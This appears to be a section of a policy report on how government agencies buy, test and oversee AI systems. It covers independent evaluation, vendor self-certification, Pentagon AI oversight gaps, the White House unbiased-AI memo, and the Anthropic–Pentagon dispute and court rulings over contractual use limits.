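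A person the system rejects should get a reason, a deadline for a human decision and an appeal to an official who can overrule the supplier. ID.me's terms instead send disputes to private arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days, according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *ID.me terms required for IRS sign-in* (2026). An agency can forbid such a clause for anyone using a public service. It can also let people prove their identity at a counter, as Login.gov does at some post offices, and accept that proof whichever company runs the website.

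## Testing and monitoring the system after it is bought

An agency that can still leave a contract needs to know when to do so. After the purchase, the vendor usually controls most of the evidence on how well the system works, and that evidence can mislead the agency even if no one lies.

| Evidence | How it can flatter the product | What the agency should have instead |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The supplier chooses cases its product handles well | Results on cases the supplier has never seen |
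| Logs | The supplier decides what to record and treats the rest as a trade secret | A full copy on the agency's own computers |
| On-site engineers | They fix faults before anyone counts them | A list of every repair, and a test without them |
| Reported savings | The supplier guesses how long the work used to take | Times measured before the system arrived |

An agency can easily overlook how much a system depends on the supplier's on-site engineers. Suppose a supplier stations five people in an office to adjust the software and correct bad output by hand. Managers see a system that works. If the supplier moves the five to another customer after a year, the software will perform worse, and the agency may not know why.

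Buyers, like vendors, favor figures that make a system look good. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees AI at the Pentagon, said that AI could draft in five hours a report to Congress that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time, according to Fortune (2026). The Pentagon owed Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020. If AI saved 195 hours on each, it would free 273,000 hours a year, the work of about 130 people. But the five hours produce only a draft, and if someone then spends 60 hours checking its figures, the saving per report falls to 135 hours.

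### An independent evaluation, step by step

Suppose an office that decides 10,000 benefit claims a month buys an AI tool to draft its decisions. Before the tool arrives, the evaluator measures a baseline by timing a random sample of claims and asking experienced staff to recheck the decisions. Claims take 40 minutes on average, and 6 percent of decisions are wrong.

After the launch, the supplier reports that a claim takes 25 minutes, which would save 2,500 hours a month. The evaluator finds that staff spend another nine minutes per claim checking the draft and an average of three minutes per claim redoing bad ones. A claim therefore takes 37 minutes, and the real saving is 500 hours a month.

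Some teams should go without the tool for the first few months as a comparison group, because other changes during that time can also affect results. The Pentagon eliminated about 78,000 civilian positions in 2025, roughly 10 percent of the total, and GAO found that it had no plan to review the impact, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. An office that lost a tenth of its staff in the year it adopted AI would struggle to separate the effects of the cuts from those of the tool without such a group.

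The evaluator should next test the tool on old claims with known correct answers, say 500 of them, that the supplier has never seen. If the tool gets 455 right, its accuracy is 91 percent, give or take about 2.5 points, and a supplier that advertises 97 percent should explain the difference. The test should run where the supplier can't record the questions and train the tool on them. The evaluator should repeat the test after every major update.

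One overall score can hide the failures that matter. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice report, cites 2024 press reporting on Maven, the Pentagon's targeting program. Its software correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 percent in snow, while soldiers did so 84 percent of the time. If one test image in ten had shown snow, the overall score would have been 57 percent, and a commander in a cold country could not have seen the weakness from that number. Newer versions may well do better, but buyers still need separate results for each condition. They also need the rates of misses and false alarms, which Rhombus Power's advertised accuracy left out.

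The evaluator also needs logs of what staff asked the tool, which version answered, what it produced and what staff did next. If staff approve 99 percent of the drafts, the drafts may be excellent, or staff may have stopped reading them. The evaluator can find out by planting 50 drafts with known errors in a training exercise and counting how many of the errors staff catch.

A supplier does not have to hold the logs. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security users, records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. This protects military secrets, but it also means that the scores go unread unless an official reads them.

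Someone other than the program office should pay the evaluator, because the office that chose the product wants it to succeed. The money could come from a central test office or an auditor, or the agency could set aside a fixed share of the contract at the start, such as $200,000 (2 percent) of a $10 million contract. The evaluator should have no other business with the supplier and should be free to publish bad results. Imperial College London's evaluation of Palantir's NHS platform meets only part of this standard, since the body that runs the platform commissioned it.

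Finally, an official outside the program office needs the power to suspend the system. The agency should write down in advance when that would happen, for example if accuracy on the held-back claims falls below 88 percent, or if more than 6 percent of final decisions are wrong for two months in a row. The official can suspend the system for a single type of claim, and the office needs enough staff to handle those claims by hand. If no outside official can suspend the system, the agency can ignore the evaluation, much as FEMA kept its vendor for another year after staff had noticed a flaw in the damage model.

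In combat, suddenly losing a flawed tool can be more dangerous than continuing to use it. A commander could therefore have the right to overrule an order to stop using the tool, in writing and for a limited time. A tool that summarizes meetings may need only an afternoon of testing on 50 cases.

### Who tests military AI

Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon relied on Scale AI, one of its suppliers of language models, to develop a framework for testing such models in military use. Scale has real expertise, and developing a framework is not the same as evaluating a product. But Scale has since sold a 49 percent stake to Meta, which makes its own models, so Scale has a large interest in what the tests measure.

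Industry leaders want to let "more mature vendors" certify that they have tested their own software. Toh and Ayoub compare this to the Federal Aviation Administration letting Boeing oversee some of its own inspections, a practice that experts believe contributed to the design flaws behind two fatal crashes.

The Pentagon had trouble checking what vendors told it. In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, its office for working with Silicon Valley, began asking vendors to fill in worksheets on topics such as how they evaluated performance. A review the next year found that vendors often left out even basic details of how their algorithms worked. It also found that the Pentagon lacked suitable staff and tools to check compliance and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor."

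Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since halved the staff of the office that oversees tests of major weapons and ended its contractor support. The office covers 268 systems. Weak testing can also cost more than it saves. The Army had spent about $1.5 billion on Microsoft's headset for soldiers when a congressman revealed that most of the soldiers had reported at least one physical impairment from wearing it. A year earlier, auditors had found that the program had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would be comfortable using it.

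The Brennan Center report also shows how fast some suppliers have grown. Palantir's yearly defense revenue rose from $15 million in 2011 to $903 million in 2025, and Anduril's from $27 million in 2019 to $912 million. The Army has combined 75 Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion. Neither company dominates defense spending, since each earned little more than 1 percent of Lockheed Martin's $76 billion. Their fast growth may also simply reflect good products.

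When an agency chooses an evaluator, the ties between suppliers matter more than their size. For example, the drone makers Saildrone and Shield AI rely on Palantir for key components. An agency looking for a qualified company to test Palantir's software may find that many candidates do business with Palantir.

Gaps in the rules add to the problem. Suppliers must certify their costs on some contracts that lack price competition, but Congress has raised the threshold for this requirement from $100,000 in 1962 to $10 million. Commercial products are exempt, and the Pentagon has treated software licenses for Maven as commercial. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review certain systems, but allows an exception for "urgent military need", which it does not define. In 2019 the department said that no weapon had ever required the review.

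The Pentagon also has few people working on department-wide AI safeguards. Its responsible-AI office had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, as Oliverio reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), citing a GAO audit. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other priorities, including guidance on generative AI.

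Each military service and defense agency is responsible for testing its own systems, so the office doesn't test every one. The audit suggests that some services and agencies also need help. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each, a small sample of the 378 uses that the department reported. Four said that none of the requirements for that use matched the department's responsible-AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor its output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

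The department accepted GAO's recommendations to address the staffing and define the council's role, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The chain of command may be harder to fix. The Pentagon's chief AI officer used to report to the deputy secretary, but since August 2025 has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The under secretary, Michael, is also responsible for getting AI into use quickly.

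### The case for speed and commercial products

The Pentagon has good reasons to hurry. Rival countries are investing heavily in military AI, and a system can't protect anyone while it spends a year in testing. Military leaders credit Maven with greatly reducing the time it takes to find and strike targets. Commercial products, unlike custom systems, have often been used for years by other customers. Requiring detailed cost reports can also drive away small companies, leaving the Pentagon with the same few large ones.

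Commercial use reveals ordinary faults but rarely tests how a product performs against an enemy. Drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine fell short of their advertised range and were vulnerable to jamming. Supporters of faster buying can fairly reply that the companies learned this by sending drones to a war. The sensible compromise is to start small, as Maven's managers eventually did, and buy more if the first purchases work.

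Cutting the number of testers does not speed up testing. Once the evaluator has assembled the held-back cases, running them may take only hours, but finding people who can build a good test takes much longer. In its 2022 plan, the Pentagon argued that trustworthy systems would be adopted faster, because troops hesitate to use equipment they doubt. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology similarly told Oliverio that responsible AI should mean the same as AI that works in operations.

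### The White House memo on unbiased AI

Civilian agencies also depend on vendors' accounts of their own products. On December 11, 2025, the White House budget office issued memo M-26-04, which requires the language models that agencies buy to answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty and be politically neutral. Vendors must document their products, for example by summarizing how they trained a model and how it scored on standard tests, and must give users a way to report answers that break these rules.

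Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, welcomes these aims but argues that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves. The memo sets no minimum level of detail for the documents and does not require an independent evaluation. Users' complaints usually go to the vendor, which decides whether anything is wrong. Agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although most of the main model developers already had contracts. Hickok's organization has campaigned for independent evaluation for years, but the complaints procedure creates a clear conflict of interest regardless of the organization's position.

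Agencies can do more than the memo requires. Another memo, M-25-22, an April 2025 memo on buying AI, calls for independent evaluation, and Hickok describes the two memos as complementary. According to GovWin IQ's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request*, GSA says it ran reliability tests before awarding multiyear contracts for USAi, its shared AI service. But the government has said USAi has no guardrails beyond those of the model providers.

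Political neutrality is harder to test than accuracy, but an evaluator can test part of it by asking the model, say, 200 pairs of questions that differ only in the party they name. If the model refuses to answer 12 questions about one party and 30 about the other, the agency should find out why. Whoever writes the questions should be independent of both the supplier, which could leave out pairs its model might handle badly, and the administration, which may have a political interest in the result.

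### Who sets the limits on use

Testing measures how well a system performs a task, but someone has to decide which tasks officials may give it. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over that decision. The company had won an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That fall, the Pentagon asked it to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

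On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use emergency powers to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The formal designation followed in letters dated March 3. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

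In the Pentagon's view, such limits give a private company control over public decisions. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. A commander in the middle of an operation can't wait for a supplier to interpret its terms. With several suppliers, the military could also end up with different rules for each product. People who like Anthropic's two limits might dislike another company's, such as a refusal to help defend a particular ally.

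The opposing view is that a supplier's limits are a useful check where public rules are weak. The directive on autonomous weapons does not prohibit them. "Lawful" surveillance can include buying location data from brokers instead of seeking a warrant, and Anthropic argued that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do with such data when they wrote existing law. The company also said it based its limits on its knowledge of how its models fail. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree.

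These limits do not fit the usual pattern of vendor capture, because Anthropic lost business over them. They are also a weak check, because a customer can replace the supplier. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic by September 2026. Few agencies could leave that fast without the exit terms described earlier.

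The two limits also need different decision-makers. Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and an independent evaluator could test that claim. Whether the government should conduct mass surveillance is a political question that Congress should settle. If public rules covered both, much less would depend on a supplier's contract.

In June 2026, the administration issued a memorandum replacing the Biden administration's framework for AI in national security. It bars unlawful surveillance and makes commanders accountable for how they use AI. It also directs agencies to use contract terms that stop any company from disabling or materially changing a system, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The White House describes this as a ban on doing either without prior approval. This sensibly protects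 against a supplier switching off a system during a war, but it could also delay an urgent safety fix. The memorandum also ordered an updated directive on autonomous weapons, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

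Two courts have reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. They considered separate designations under different laws, so a win in one case does not decide the other.

| | California district court, August 27 | Washington appeals court, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Was Claude a supply chain risk? | No. Anthropic could not reach the model once the Pentagon had deployed it | Yes. Built-in restrictions had stopped some government tasks |
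| Why did the government act? | To punish the company's criticism | Because the company refused an essential contract term |
| Was the process fair? | No | Yes |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The designation stands, by two votes to one |

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit also pointed to a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. It held that the dispute had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at hostile states and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

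The California court judged the refusals less harshly. One episode the government cited repeatedly involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The court also noted that the government's whole justification for its three actions was a four-page memo, written after two of them.

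That memo came from Michael, who had also negotiated with Anthropic and profited from selling a stake in its rival xAI. Trump and Hegseth made the decisions and had publicly objected to Anthropic's position, so an official without that financial tie might have written the same memo. Reviewers should still compare the date of the sale with the dates of the negotiations.

Nobody disputes that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. Anthropic's lawyer argued that a dissatisfied government could simply not buy Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the tech industry association CCIA called the appeals ruling troubling and warned of uncertainty for contractors. CCIA's members have an obvious interest in that argument, but buyers also have reason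 to worry, because a supplier that fears a government-wide ban may hesitate to tell an agency that its product is not ready for a task. Such warnings are some of the most useful evidence an evaluator can get.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the government. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, and the September ruling stands unless the full court sets it aside.
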